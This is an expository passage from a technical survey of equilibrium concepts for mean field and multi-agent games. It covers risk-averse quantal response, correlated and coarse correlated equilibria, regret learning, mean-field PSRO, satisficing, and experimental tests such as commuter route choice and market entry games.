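The main result concerns computation. In no-regret learning, each player adjusts its play so that its average reward approaches that of its best fixed action in hindsight. This generally leads only to a correlated pattern of play, not to a Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that for suitable penalties and levels of noise, the players' average strategies form a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. In an earlier version, Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, the condition for two players becomes

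$$\alpha_1 \tau_1\, \alpha_2 \tau_2 \ge 1$$

for two combinations of penalty and noise. One is the Kullback-Leibler penalty with the log-barrier $\nu(\pi) = -\sum_a \log \pi(a)$. The other is entropy with the reverse penalty, which swaps the true and distorted odds.

The rewards do not appear in this condition. The proof treats the adversaries as extra players, and each adversary's loss contains its player's reward term with the opposite sign. These terms cancel when we add the losses, leaving only the functions that describe noise.

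This does not contradict the hardness of Nash equilibrium, because players approach Nash behavior only if $\alpha$ and $\tau$ both go to zero, and the condition excludes that. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two identical players have log-barrier noise with $\alpha = 0.1$. They choose an action that is better by 1 about 91% of the time. The condition then requires $\tau \ge 10$. At $\tau = 10$, the adversary can change the relative odds of two moves by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so players who make this few mistakes must come close to assuming the worst case.

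Neither risk aversion nor noisy choice alone guarantees that an equilibrium is easy to compute. Risk-averse Nash equilibria can be as hard to compute as ordinary ones, and the noise needed to make a quantal response equilibrium tractable depends on the game's rewards and number of actions. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) studies firms that set prices without knowing their rivals' types, and finds that stronger risk aversion makes a sufficient condition for a unique equilibrium harder to meet.

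Mazumdar and colleagues extended the result to games with several steps by working backward from the last one. In their test, two agents cross a grid with a cliff, and each agent's moves become less reliable depending on where the other is. The second agent stays far from the cliff if it is very cautious, but when it is less cautious it reaches its goal, and the first agent waits for the path to clear before setting out. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that a form of Q-learning converges in discounted two-player games with no last step.

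The guarantee weakens as the number of players grows, because each player's noise must outweigh the sum of terms from all the others. For $n$ identical players, this would mean $\alpha\tau \ge n-1$ if each term is $1/\tau$ as before. The number of samples needed to learn an unknown game also grows with the product of the players' numbers of actions, which is $2^{100}$ for a hundred players with two actions each.

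### Several mean fields at once

The mean field version replaces uncertainty about opponents' moves with uncertainty about the start. A policy $\pi$ now produces one mean field $\mu^k$ for each start $k$, and action values $Q^\pi_{k,t}$ against each of them. The cost of a choice in state $x$ at time $t$ is

$$c_t(x) = \frac1\tau \log \sum_k w_k \exp\!\Big(-\tau \sum_u \pi_t(u \mid x)\, Q^\pi_{k,t}(x,u)\Big) + \alpha\,\nu(\pi_t(\cdot \mid x)).$$

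A policy is a mean field risk-averse quantal response equilibrium if it minimises this cost in every state and at every step, given the agent's own later choices and the mean fields that the policy produces. If $\nu$ is negative entropy, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi_t(u \mid x) \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac1\alpha \sum_k \hat p_k\, Q^\pi_{k,t}(x,u)\Big),$$

where $\hat p$ is the adversary's choice of odds in that state. Agents therefore use softmax on values averaged over the starts, but with distorted odds. With a single start there is nothing to distort, and the result is the logit equilibrium.

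The effects of noise and caution can be seen separately in the left-or-right game with $b = 0$ if only half the agents start in the centre. The others all start on the same side, which is the right with probability 0.9 and the left with probability 0.1. The agents in the centre do not know which side it is.

| Agents in the centre | Share of them going left | Probability they act on for the rare start | Reward, rare start | Reward, common start |
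|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, risk-neutral | 90% | 10% | −0.86 | −0.46 |
| Noisy (α = 0.1) | 78% | 10% | −0.71 | −0.44 |
| Risk-averse (τ = 10) | 66% | 34% | −0.60 | −0.45 |
| Both | 64% | 31% | −0.59 | −0.45 |

Risk aversion and noise protect the agents from the rare start, because both move them away from the side that would then be overcrowded. In this game, risk aversion also raises the average reward from −0.50 to −0.46, since agents crowd less from either start.

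The cost weights each possible starting population by its true probability $w_k$ in every state and at every step, so the model omits what agents could infer about the start from their own state. In the epidemic game, an agent that begins infected can rule out a start without infection, but its cost still gives that start full weight. Agents must also know every possible start and its probability, and correctly forecast the mean field for each. This takes more computation than an ordinary equilibrium requires, so the noise is the only form of bounded rationality in the model.

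Other recent models include uncertainty about something other than the starting population. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who do not know the transition probabilities and plan for the worst ones in a given set. The population's path then becomes random, so the agents use policies that depend on the realised population. Jeloka and colleagues wanted to avoid such policies. In a model by Delarue and Lavigne (2026), Nature distorts the probabilities subject to an entropy penalty, and the population actually follows the distorted probabilities, whereas the adversary in Jeloka and colleagues' model exists only in the agents' planning.

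### Existence, large populations and convergence

Jeloka and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if rewards and transitions are Lipschitz continuous in the mean field. The risk term is convex in the policy and $\nu$ is strictly convex, so each set of mean fields has exactly one best response, which changes continuously with those mean fields.

They also prove that if $N$ agents all use the equilibrium policy, an agent that changes its choices at a single time step can lower its cost by at most order $1/\sqrt N$. The constant in this bound can grow exponentially with the length of the game, as in the bounds of Yardim and colleagues.

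Fixed point iteration converges if $\alpha$ is large enough, by the same contraction argument as for the other softened equilibria. The printed proof treats the adversary's odds as fixed when the mean fields change, but the odds also shift, and they shift more when $\tau$ is high. A large enough $\alpha$ still guarantees convergence, but the bound on $\alpha$ that accounts for this shift rises with risk aversion.

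Unlike the condition of Mazumdar and colleagues, this threshold depends on the game. The mean field version therefore applies to large populations but does not guarantee that the same noise and caution work for all rewards. A second theorem covers fictitious play without assuming monotonicity, but it also requires a large $\alpha$, so it does not show that averaging helps at lower temperatures.

Risk aversion can stabilize the iteration without noise. In the example above, exact risk-neutral agents switch sides in every round, but at $\tau = 10$ the responses settle at 66%. Risk-averse agents hedge between left and right because each is better from one of the starts. If one action is better from every start, they have no reason to hedge, and their best response can still jump when the crowd changes.

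### Seven test games

The experiments cover seven games. In the epidemic game, the population can start in four ways, with everyone in one state, everyone in the other, half in each, or 80% in one and 20% in the other. In the congestion game, agents move along a line of four places. Each agent loses twice the share of agents at its own place, plus 0.1 whenever it moves. The agents may start evenly spread, all at one end, or in one of two uneven patterns.

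Jeloka and colleagues compared their equilibrium with entropy-regularised policies computed for each starting population, and with a risk-neutral policy for the average over starting populations. The distance in the table is how much one more round of the risk-averse loop would change the policy at the time step where the change is largest.

| Policy computed for | Epidemic: distance | Epidemic: return | Congestion: distance | Congestion: return |
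|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start 1 | 0.090 | −22.003 | 0.022 | −3.295 |
| Start 2 | 0.013 | −22.189 | 0.145 | −3.290 |
| Start 3 | 0.056 | −22.201 | 0.017 | −3.295 |
| Start 4 | 0.049 | −22.171 | 0.036 | −3.295 |
| Average over starts | 0.032 | −22.135 | 0.004 | −3.293 |
| Risk-averse equilibrium | 0 | −22.165 | 0 | −3.294 |

The distance comes from Jeloka and colleagues' own objective, so their equilibrium has a distance of zero by construction, though they take the zeros as evidence of robustness. The returns, which do not depend on that objective, hardly differ. The epidemic returns lie within 1% of one another, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.06 each, and all the congestion returns lie within their uncertainty of 0.008.

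These returns are also a weak measure of protection from bad starts, because they are averages over all the starts. Each one measures how a single agent would do in a population that follows the risk-averse equilibrium, not what would happen if everyone adopted the policy for the wrong start, as in the example of the mistaken health report.

High temperatures probably explain much of the similarity, because agents that choose this randomly behave almost the same whichever starting population they plan for. The epidemic runs used a temperature of $\alpha = 5$, at which an agent picks the better of two actions only 52% of the time when their values differ by 0.5. The congestion runs used $\alpha = 15$.

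Comparing the risk-averse policy with the risk-neutral average policy isolates the effect of risk aversion, because both have the same noise. The two policies were identical in a treasure hunt with ten nearly equal starting populations, and in rock, paper, scissors, where the best policy was the same from every starting population. They differed most in a small beach game, where the risk-averse policy earned 0.065 and the average policy earned −0.052. Part of that advantage may come from testing both policies against the population that the risk-averse policy produces. All the runs set $\tau = 1/\alpha$, so they never varied caution while holding noise fixed.

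Replacing entropy with the log-barrier gave similar results. In the epidemic game, the return was −22.232 for the risk-averse policy and −22.218 for the average one. In the beach game, the returns were 0.010 and −0.037, respectively.

A deep learning version handles games that are too large for tables or whose rules are unknown. It trains a separate network to estimate action values for each possible starting population, and a single policy network to minimise the risk-averse cost. In the epidemic game, its mean fields differed from the exact ones by about 0.001. Since each start needs its own value network, a long list of possible starts would take a lot of computation.

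Jeloka and colleagues also ran the iteration without a regulariser and concluded that neither tractability nor convergence is guaranteed without noisy choice. This agrees with their theorem, in which a large $\alpha$ produces the contraction and risk aversion does not contribute. In the two-player result of Mazumdar and colleagues, by contrast, more risk aversion can compensate for less noise.

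## Equilibria that ask for less than a best response

The models so far change how agents choose, plan or forecast, but in nearly all of them an equilibrium policy must still respond to the crowd it produces. Some researchers weaken that requirement. Their agents may follow a mediator's recommendations, learn from regret about past choices, or settle for a policy that is good enough.

### Following a mediator

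A traffic light coordinates drivers without forcing them. A driver who sees green knows that the cross traffic sees red, and so has good reason to go. Robert Aumann brought this idea into game theory in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws recommendations for all players from a publicly known probability distribution and tells each player only its own. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by disobeying after hearing its recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide before the draw whether to commit to following their recommendations, and none gains by opting out.

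With infinitely many agents, there is no direct way to define a draw of one policy for each. Muller, Elie and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, use the fact that only the share of agents with each policy matters. Their mediator draws a distribution $\nu$ over deterministic policies, then gives each agent a policy $\pi$ drawn from $\nu$. Let $J(\hat\pi, \nu)$ be the expected reward from $\hat\pi$ when the population's policies have distribution $\nu$. The mediator's odds are a correlated equilibrium if

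$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(u(\pi), \nu) - J(\pi, \nu)\big] \le 0$$

for every rule $u$ that replaces recommended policies with others. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, the condition covers only rules that return the same policy whatever the recommendation.

The mediator's draw affects all agents at once, so it does not average out as their individual random moves do, and the mean field is random even without common shocks. Campi and Fischer (2020), in *Correlated equilibria and mean field games*, had earlier described the mediator by the joint probabilities of an agent's recommendation and the mean field's path. Their definition needs the extra condition that the path is the one that results when everyone obeys. Muller and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent.

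### What correlation can achieve

In the version of the left-or-right game where agents want company, the payoff is $m$ for going left and $1-m$ for going right. A mediator tosses a coin and tells either 70% or 30% of agents to go left and the rest to go right. An agent told to go left infers that left is the larger side with probability 0.7, because more agents hear "left" in that case. It expects $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ from going left and 0.42 from going right, so it obeys. Neither split is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent who knew the split would always join the larger side. Agents obey only because their instructions give them partial information about the split.

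Campi and Fischer solve a two-step example in which agents want to be in the majority state. The crowd follows one of four equally likely paths, and on each path half the agents are told to do nothing. These agents still consider all four paths equally likely, so moving toward either state isn't worth the effort. The other half learn which state will attract the majority first and make the effort to stay there.

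Coarse correlated equilibria can reach outcomes that are better for everyone than any Nash equilibrium. To see this, we can adapt a three-action game from Muller and colleagues. Suppose agents on the left can also clean up. Cleaning reduces an agent's own reward by 0.05, and everyone on the left gains the share of agents who clean. One agent's cleaning makes no noticeable difference, so nobody cleans in a Nash equilibrium, and the average reward is at most 1. Now let a mediator send everyone left to clean with probability 0.95 and everyone right with probability 0.05:

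- An agent that commits expects $0.95 \times 1.95 + 0.05 \times 1 = 1.9025$.
- An agent that opts out and always goes left without cleaning expects $0.95 \times 2 = 1.90$.
- An agent that opts out and always goes right expects 0.05.

Committing is slightly better, because an agent that opts out is alone whenever the crowd goes right. This is not a correlated equilibrium, since an agent that has just heard "clean" would rather go left and not clean. A contract or something similar has to hold agents to their commitment.

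In some games, a mediator cannot help. In the mean field prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a reward 1 higher than cooperating, so agents would opt out of any scheme that recommended cooperation. In the original left-or-right game, where agents avoid each other, the Nash equilibrium is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. Muller and colleagues prove a related result for monotone games whose rewards are linear in the mean field and whose transitions do not depend on the population. In these games, averaging the recommendations of a coarse correlated equilibrium gives a Nash equilibrium.

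*Coarse correlated equilibria in linear quadratic mean field games* (Campi, Cannerozzi and Cartellier, 2023) applies the idea to countries that cut greenhouse gas emissions and are tempted to leave the effort to others. The model has a unique Nash equilibrium. Simple coarse correlated equilibria give much higher payoffs and more abatement than the Nash equilibrium, though none does as well as a planner who could dictate everyone's behavior.

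Infinitely many coarse correlated equilibria can exist alongside a unique Nash equilibrium, so the mediator has to choose among them. *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas, 2026) lets the mediator maximise its own criterion, using the fact that both this criterion and the agents' conditions are linear in the mediator's probabilities. In the cleaning example, a mediator who wants the highest average reward and gives everyone the same recommendation should send them left to clean 95.2% of the time, at which point agents are only just willing to commit. The paper's learning algorithm comes within order $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the optimum after $k$ rounds. It does not require monotonicity, but the proof assumes that the best way to opt out is always unique.

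### Existence and finite populations

Every finite game with $N$ players has a correlated equilibrium, but a mean field game may have none if its rewards are discontinuous. An example is the earlier game in which the reward for going right is 0, and the reward for going left is 1 if at most half the agents go left and $-1$ otherwise. This game has neither a Nash equilibrium nor a coarse correlated equilibrium. However, a mediator can get arbitrarily close to a coarse correlated equilibrium by sending either exactly half the agents left or slightly more than half, with equal probability. The average reward for going left is then 0, the same as for going right, so agents have almost nothing to gain by opting out. With any fixed split, exploitability is at least 0.5. Muller and colleagues give a similar game and prove that approximate correlated equilibria exist in all the games they consider.

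If $N$ agents use a mean field correlated equilibrium, one agent's gain from deviating is at most of order $1/\sqrt N$, provided rewards and transitions are Lipschitz continuous and the mediator chooses among finitely many distributions. For other mediators, the proof gives only a bound of order $N^{-1/4}$ when transitions depend on the population. In the other direction, Campi and Fischer prove that any limit of symmetric correlated equilibria of $N$-player games, as $N$ grows, is a correlated equilibrium of the mean field game.

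### Learning from regret

A population can also reach such an equilibrium without a mediator, by playing the same game many times. Suppose everyone uses policy $\pi^i$ in round $i$. The average regret after $k$ rounds is how much more per round an agent would have earned with the best single policy in hindsight:

$$\max_{\hat\pi} \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^k \big[J(\hat\pi, \pi^i) - J(\pi^i, \pi^i)\big].$$

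Suppose a mediator picks one of the $k$ rounds at random and has everyone repeat what they played in it. The most an agent could gain by opting out equals its average regret. If this average vanishes, the history of play therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, as long as that set is not empty. Correlated equilibria require a stricter test, based on what an agent would have earned by replacing each policy with another in every round where it used that policy.

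Regret matching is a simple rule for reducing regret. For each policy, agents keep a running total of how much higher their payoff would have been under that policy. They choose among the policies with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. In the left-or-right game with $b=0$, suppose 60% go left in the first round. The payoff is $-0.6$ for left and $-0.4$ for right, and the average is $-0.52$. Only right has a positive total, so everyone goes right in the second round and receives $-1$. The totals are now 0.92 for left and 0.12 for right, so 88% go left in the third round. In the next two rounds, 51% and then 50% go left.

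The average regret of this rule falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt k$ against any sequence of bounded rewards, even one that an opponent chooses. Everyone else's learning produces one such sequence, so agents don't need to forecast the crowd. They do need to find out what other policies would have earned, as a driver might from traffic reports. Learners may end up at a coarse correlated equilibrium that is not Nash, so the guarantee does not conflict with the hardness of computing Nash equilibria.

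Under many natural learning rules, regret never vanishes. When agents best-respond to the previous round in this game, for example, each would have lost half as much by staying on one side. Fictitious play has the same problem if agents actually play each best response. Muller and colleagues therefore propose joint fictitious play, in which everyone plays the average of past best responses. They prove that the average regret of both joint fictitious play and mirror descent falls as $1/\tau$ in continuous learning time $\tau$, without assuming monotonicity or contraction. In a biased game of rock, paper, scissors, both algorithms kept cycling, and the cycle approximated a coarse correlated equilibrium.

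Vanishing regret is a weak prediction on its own. In the cleaning example, agents clean 95% of the time although cleaning is always worse for the individual. Mirror descent and joint fictitious play rule this out, because under these learning rules agents eventually abandon any action that is always worse than another by a fixed amount.

### Mean-field PSRO

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are a family of algorithms that solve a large game through a series of small ones. They start with one policy and repeat two steps:

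1. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game in which agents may use only the policies collected so far.
2. Compute a best response to that equilibrium among all policies, and add it to the collection.

The algorithm stops when the best response is already in the collection. In a game with few players, the first step uses a table of what each policy earns against each combination of the others, and averages the entries to get payoffs against mixtures. Muller, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, explain why this averaging fails in a mean field game. Suppose the reward for going left is $-m^2$, where $m$ is the fraction of agents who go left. The reward is $-1$ if everyone goes left and 0 if everyone goes right, so averaging gives $-0.5$ for an even split, but the true reward is $-0.25$.

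Their mean-field version replaces the table with a separate method for each type of equilibrium. To find a Nash equilibrium, it searches numerically for the mixture of collected policies with the lowest exploitability. To find a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, it runs regret matching on the collected policies. This produces a long list of equally weighted crowds, and a linear program then chooses better weights. The new weights make the approximation more accurate and usually leave fewer crowds with positive weight. If errors in the estimated payoffs are at most $e$, the new weights are at most $4e$ worse than the best ones.

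A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the algorithm must eventually stop. When it does, it has found an equilibrium of the full game, up to the error allowed in the restricted games. The algorithm could take a very long time to stop, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the length of the game.

Muller and colleagues tested PSRO on four games. In two small games without time steps, it reached all three kinds of equilibrium to numerical precision within a few iterations. One of these was a version of rock, paper, scissors in which fictitious play and mirror descent did not find a good equilibrium. In two larger games, one about crowds and one about predators and prey, an agent's possible gain from deviating quickly fell to about 0.1 for the correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, but the search for a Nash equilibrium was much slower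 than fictitious play or mirror descent. All the tests used exact best responses, so the analyst still has to solve the optimisation problem even though PSRO relaxes the equilibrium condition.

### A policy that no small change improves

Bounded rationality is the explicit motive of Subramanian and Mahajan, in *A policy gradient algorithm to compute boundedly rational stationary mean field equilibria*. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they accept something good enough instead of searching for the best. Their agents play a stationary game and consider only policies $\pi_\theta$ described by a few numbers $\theta$. Let $V_{\theta,\mu}(x)$ be the discounted reward from state $x$ if the crowd stays at $\mu$. A gradient-based equilibrium satisfies two conditions:

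$$\nabla_\theta V_{\theta,\mu}(x) = 0 \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad \mu \text{ stays unchanged when everyone uses } \pi_\theta.$$

To first order, then, a small change in $\theta$ does not change the agent's payoff. The algorithm simulates the crowd that the current policy produces, estimates the gradient while holding that crowd fixed, and moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction of the gradient. Subramanian and Mahajan prove that if the algorithm converges, its limit is a gradient-based equilibrium, but they do not prove that it converges. The proof also has a gap, because the algorithm finds a point where the gradient is zero on average over starting states, and nonzero gradients from different states could cancel.

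Their experiment concerns malware in a network. Each computer has a state between 0 (healthy) and 1. If its owner does nothing, the state moves a random fraction of the way toward 1, and a repair resets it to 0. The owner of a computer in state $x$ loses $(0.2 + \bar\mu)x$ per step, where $\bar\mu$ is the average state in the network, and 0.5 for each repair. The policy has one parameter, the threshold above which owners repair. The algorithm ran for 200 rounds. In each round it simulated 1,000 computers for 200 steps to estimate the crowd, then compared thresholds slightly above and below the current one. Over 100 runs, the threshold, the reward and the average state all came close to their values in the exact equilibrium. This was a favourable test, because earlier work had shown that the exact equilibrium policy is a threshold.

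In other games the two can be far apart. Suppose an agent picks a left glove and a right glove independently, each from the warm pair with probability $\theta$. The warm pair is worth 10, the thin pair 1, and odd gloves nothing. The crowd plays no role. The expected reward is

$$10\,\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2,$$

and its derivative, $22\theta - 2$, is zero only at $\theta = 1/11$. That is the worst policy of all, with a reward of 0.91, compared with 10 for the best response, $\theta = 1$. The best response does not even satisfy the definition, because it lies at the edge of the permitted range, where the gradient is 20. An algorithm that moves uphill would leave $1/11$, but from any lower starting point it would end at $\theta = 0$, with a reward of 1. The problem disappears if $\theta$ is instead the probability of taking the whole warm pair, so the prediction depends on how the modeller describes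 the policy.

Subramanian and Mahajan do not present the algorithm's path as a model of how individuals learn. An agent that ran the algorithm alone before the game would have to assume that every other agent was adjusting the same way.

### Good enough within ε

A more direct way to model satisficing is to accept any policy whose exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$, known as an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. Analysts usually treat $\varepsilon$ as a computational error, but it can also represent a gain too small for agents to pursue.

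A game usually has many $\varepsilon$-equilibria, and the definition gives no way to choose among them. In the left-or-right game with a bonus of $b=0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any share from 62% to 81% on the left is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. If the bonus rises to 0.6, the range becomes 66% to 86%. The share going left could rise from 62% to 86% or fall from 81% to 66%, so the model does not predict whether it rises or falls. A softmax model with a fixed temperature gives one share for each bonus, and that share always rises with the bonus.

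Exploitability is an average over agents, so a few of them may fall short of the best reward by much more than $\varepsilon$. If each agent must instead be within 0.1 of the best reward, the range at $b=0.5$ narrows to between 70% and 80%.

The concept fits Simon's idea of satisficing imperfectly, because an agent must know the best reward to tell that it is within $\varepsilon$ of it. Simon's satisficers stop searching once an option reaches the level they aspire to. Allowing a tolerance may not make an equilibrium easy to find either, since some of Yardim and colleagues' hardness results concern approximate equilibria.

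### What each concept requires of an agent

| Concept | What an agent must know | What an agent must compute |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium | The mediator's odds and its own recommendation | The best policy given what the recommendation reveals |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | The mediator's odds | The best single policy against those odds |
| Vanishing regret | What other policies would have earned in past rounds | Running totals |
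| Gradient-based equilibrium | The long-run crowd and the effect of small changes | The direction of improvement |
| ε-equilibrium | The crowd and the best reward available | Whether its own reward is within ε of the best |

An agent who trusts the mediator can skip the first two calculations, but one who wants to check the advice has to solve a planning problem in which the crowd's path is random. This is sometimes manageable, as in the emissions model, where an agent thinking of opting out needs to know only the crowd's average path, not all the paths the mediator might draw.

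Regret matching becomes impractical in long games if agents keep a total for every policy, which would mean $2^{100}$ totals in the epidemic game. Mirror descent keeps only one total for each action in each state at each time step, or 200 in the same game.

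## Tests against human behaviour and recorded data

When people in a laboratory choose between options that lose value as more people choose them, the average number choosing each option often comes close to the Nash prediction, but individual behaviour fits it much less well. Some people keep switching, and others follow rules that differ from person to person. Quantal response and level-k models often describe such choices better than Nash equilibrium does, but modellers usually set the quantal response temperature or the mix of levels in the level-k model after seeing the data.

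### Choosing between two roads

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, ran an experiment much like the left-or-right game. In each session, 18 people chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With $n_M$ people on the main road and $n_S$ on the side road, the travel times were $6 + 2n_M$ and $12 + 3n_S$, and the payoff from a trip was 40 minus the travel time. If 12 people take the main road and 6 take the side road, everyone receives 10 and nobody can gain by switching. The mean field Nash equilibrium has the same proportions.

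In half of the 12 sessions, people learned only their own travel time after each trip, and in the other half they learned both travel times. The table compares the results with three equilibria. The softmax row is calculated as if everyone randomises afresh in each period.

| | Average number on the side road | Standard deviation | Road changes per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, own time known | 5.98 | 1.78 | 4.8 |
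| Observed, both times known | 6.06 | 1.67 | 4.3 |
| Pure Nash equilibrium | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 5.72 | 1.98 | 7.8 |
| Softmax, α = 2 | 6.01 | 2.00 | 8.0 |

The averages are almost exactly right, but traffic did not settle in any session, and the fluctuations reduced the average payoff from 10 to a little over 9. Selten and colleagues rejected the mixed equilibrium because it predicts too few people on the side road and 72% more road changes than they saw. Softmax with a temperature of 2 corrects the average but not the number of changes, so an analyst who looked only at averages would count this game as a success for quantal response. The equilibrium condition does not specify how long an error lasts, so the model could match the number of changes better if errors persisted, for instance because some drivers always prefer the main road.

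People also reacted to their last trip in different ways. Selten and colleagues classified 44% as direct responders, who tended to change roads after a bad payoff. Another 14% did the opposite, apparently because they expected others to leave the crowded road. This resembles level 2 reasoning. The remaining 42% fitted neither pattern. Across all participants, people who changed roads more often tended to earn less.

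The cause of the fluctuations matters for a mean field model. If 18 drivers randomise independently, the share on the side road has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for 1,800 drivers. If many drivers react to yesterday's traffic in the same way, the swings may not shrink as the population grows. An experiment with only one group size cannot distinguish between these two causes.

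### Entering a market

In market entry games, each player decides whether to enter a market that becomes less profitable as more players enter. Early experiments gave mixed results, as the two-road experiments did. Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, found that groups of 20 quickly coordinated in the aggregate, although individuals followed quite different policies. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* reports that such differences did not diminish with practice. When Rapoport, Seale and Winter (2000) offered two markets, most players came to decide whether to enter by comparing total capacity with a cutoff, but chose between the markets at random.

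Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, suspected that players in earlier experiments had too little time or information. They had groups of six play the same game for 100 rounds. Staying out paid \$8, and entering paid $8 + 2(2.1 - m)$ dollars, where $m$ was the number of entrants. In a pure equilibrium, two players enter and receive \$8.20 each, while four stay out. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters with probability 0.22.

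Two models of learning, one based on reinforcement and the other on a noisy form of fictitious play, predict that players will eventually split into those who always enter and those who never do. This happened clearly only when players could see what each of the others had done. In two of the three groups with this information, the same two people were the only entrants for the last 46 rounds in one group and the last 15 in the other. The third group did this for only seven rounds. Groups that learned only the total number of entrants did little better than groups that knew only their own payoffs. In one of them, an average of three people entered per round over the last ten rounds.

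Neither learning model predicts that seeing individual choices helps players sort into those who enter and those who stay out. It probably helps because a player who sees the same two people enter every time has good reason to stay out. Nobody can follow individuals in a population of thousands, so sorting may be much slower there.

The mean field is the same whether a third of the agents always enter and the rest never do, or every agent enters with probability one third. The representative agent's policy can therefore match the population's behaviour without correctly describing any individual agent. This may not matter for predicting congestion, but it does for predicting who would suffer from a new toll.

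### When a correct average is weak evidence

In market entry games, the number of players who enter is often close to the equilibrium even the first time they play, before any learning. Daniel Kahneman called this magic, and *Coordination, “Magic,” and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (1998) tried to explain it using 12 players and a simple learning model. In Nagel's number-guessing game, by contrast, first guesses are usually far from the equilibrium of zero, and the average approaches zero only when the same group plays repeatedly.

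The difference probably comes from how people respond to one another's mistakes. In an entry game, people who expect too many entrants stay out, which leaves room for those who expect too few and enter, so opposite errors offset each other. In the guessing game, people who expect high guesses also guess high, so errors push in the same direction. Errors also offset each other in the cognitive hierarchy for the left-or-right game, where 70% of agents went left, close to the Nash share of 75%, although no level forecast the crowd correctly. In games where agents avoid crowds, an average close to Nash is therefore weak evidence that agents are rational.

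The path players take can also affect which equilibrium they reach. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design*, changed the dynamics of a laboratory game to steer players toward a particular equilibrium. The players' long-run choices, cycles and speed of convergence all agreed with evolutionary game theory.

In all these experiments, people repeat a game and carry only experience from one round to the next. Directly testing a mean field game with several steps would require many people who have a reason to plan and whose states change, as when infected people recover. Between them, Cui and Koeppl, Eich and colleagues, and Jeloka and colleagues tested the mean field versions of the logit, Boltzmann, entropy-regularised, receding-horizon and risk-averse equilibria, but only on simulated games. Their results show how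 the equilibria differ and whether algorithms can find them, but not whether people behave as the equilibria predict.

### Whether a temperature carries over to another game

Experiments on small games strongly support noisy choice. In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2018) review experiments in which players chose among three actions and stated what they expected their opponents to do. Typically, only 45% to 75% of choices were best responses to the players' stated beliefs, and larger mistakes were rarer. The beliefs were also inaccurate, though better than chance.

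To fit quantal response to such data, researchers usually assume softmax and pick the temperature that makes the observed choices most likely. The fit is often very good. Haile and colleagues quote Camerer, Ho and Chong as writing that quantal response "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash". But most of this work estimates a new temperature for each version of a game. A model that predicts behaviour in a new game needs a temperature from somewhere else, and here the record is mixed:

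- One distribution of errors explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs in the traveller's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower amount than the other.
- In auctions, a formal test rejected a single distribution.
- Camerer and colleagues found that one distribution predicted poorly across the different games they studied.
- In several studies, the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience.

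One reason for the failures is that softmax with a fixed temperature predicts less variable choices as stakes rise. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) reports an experiment by Laury and Holt in which payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred, and choices did not become less variable. A rule based on ratios of payoffs, like Luce's, fitted better.

Goeree and Louis designed a sharper test, using five games in which a row player and a column player each choose A or B. The row player gains 10 by matching the other's choice. The column player gains 50 by not matching when the row player chooses A, and 10 by not matching when the row player chooses B. Each player also receives an amount that depends only on the other's choice, and the five games differ only in these amounts. Players cannot affect these amounts through their own choices, so Nash equilibrium,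 softmax quantal response, level-k and the cognitive hierarchy all predict the same behaviour in all five games.

Players faced a new opponent in each of eight rounds. Their choices and stated beliefs differed between the games. No single temperature or distribution of levels can account for this, because each one gives the same prediction for all five games. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, allow players to differ in temperature and to misjudge the temperatures of others, but their model is still based on softmax and fails in the same way.

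The corresponding change in the left-or-right game would be to pay every agent an amount that depends on the crowd but not on the side the agent chooses. This payment would not change the game's Nash or softmax equilibria, but it would change behaviour if people in large populations are like those in the experiment.

### Can any behaviour refute quantal response?

A good fit to behaviour in a single game is little evidence for quantal response equilibrium unless the modeller restricts the errors. Haile and colleagues proved that for any finite game and any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, there are errors with mean zero that make those probabilities a quantal response equilibrium. This holds even if the errors must be independent across actions, as long as their distributions can differ.

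Suppose 90% of agents go left in the left-or-right game with $b = 0.5$. The payoff is then $-0.4$ for left and $-0.1$ for right, so most agents choose the worse side. Errors that average to zero can fit this behaviour. Let the error for right be zero, and let the error for left be $0.4$ with probability 0.9 and $-3.6$ with probability 0.1. Then 90% of agents perceive a payoff of 0 for left and go left, while the rest perceive $-4$ and go right.

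Giving both actions the same distribution of errors does not help if the errors may depend on each other. Suppose the error for right is spread evenly between $-2$ and $2$, and the error for left is 0.4 higher, or 3.6 lower when adding 0.4 would exceed 2. Both errors are then spread evenly over the same range, but left still looks better 90% of the time.

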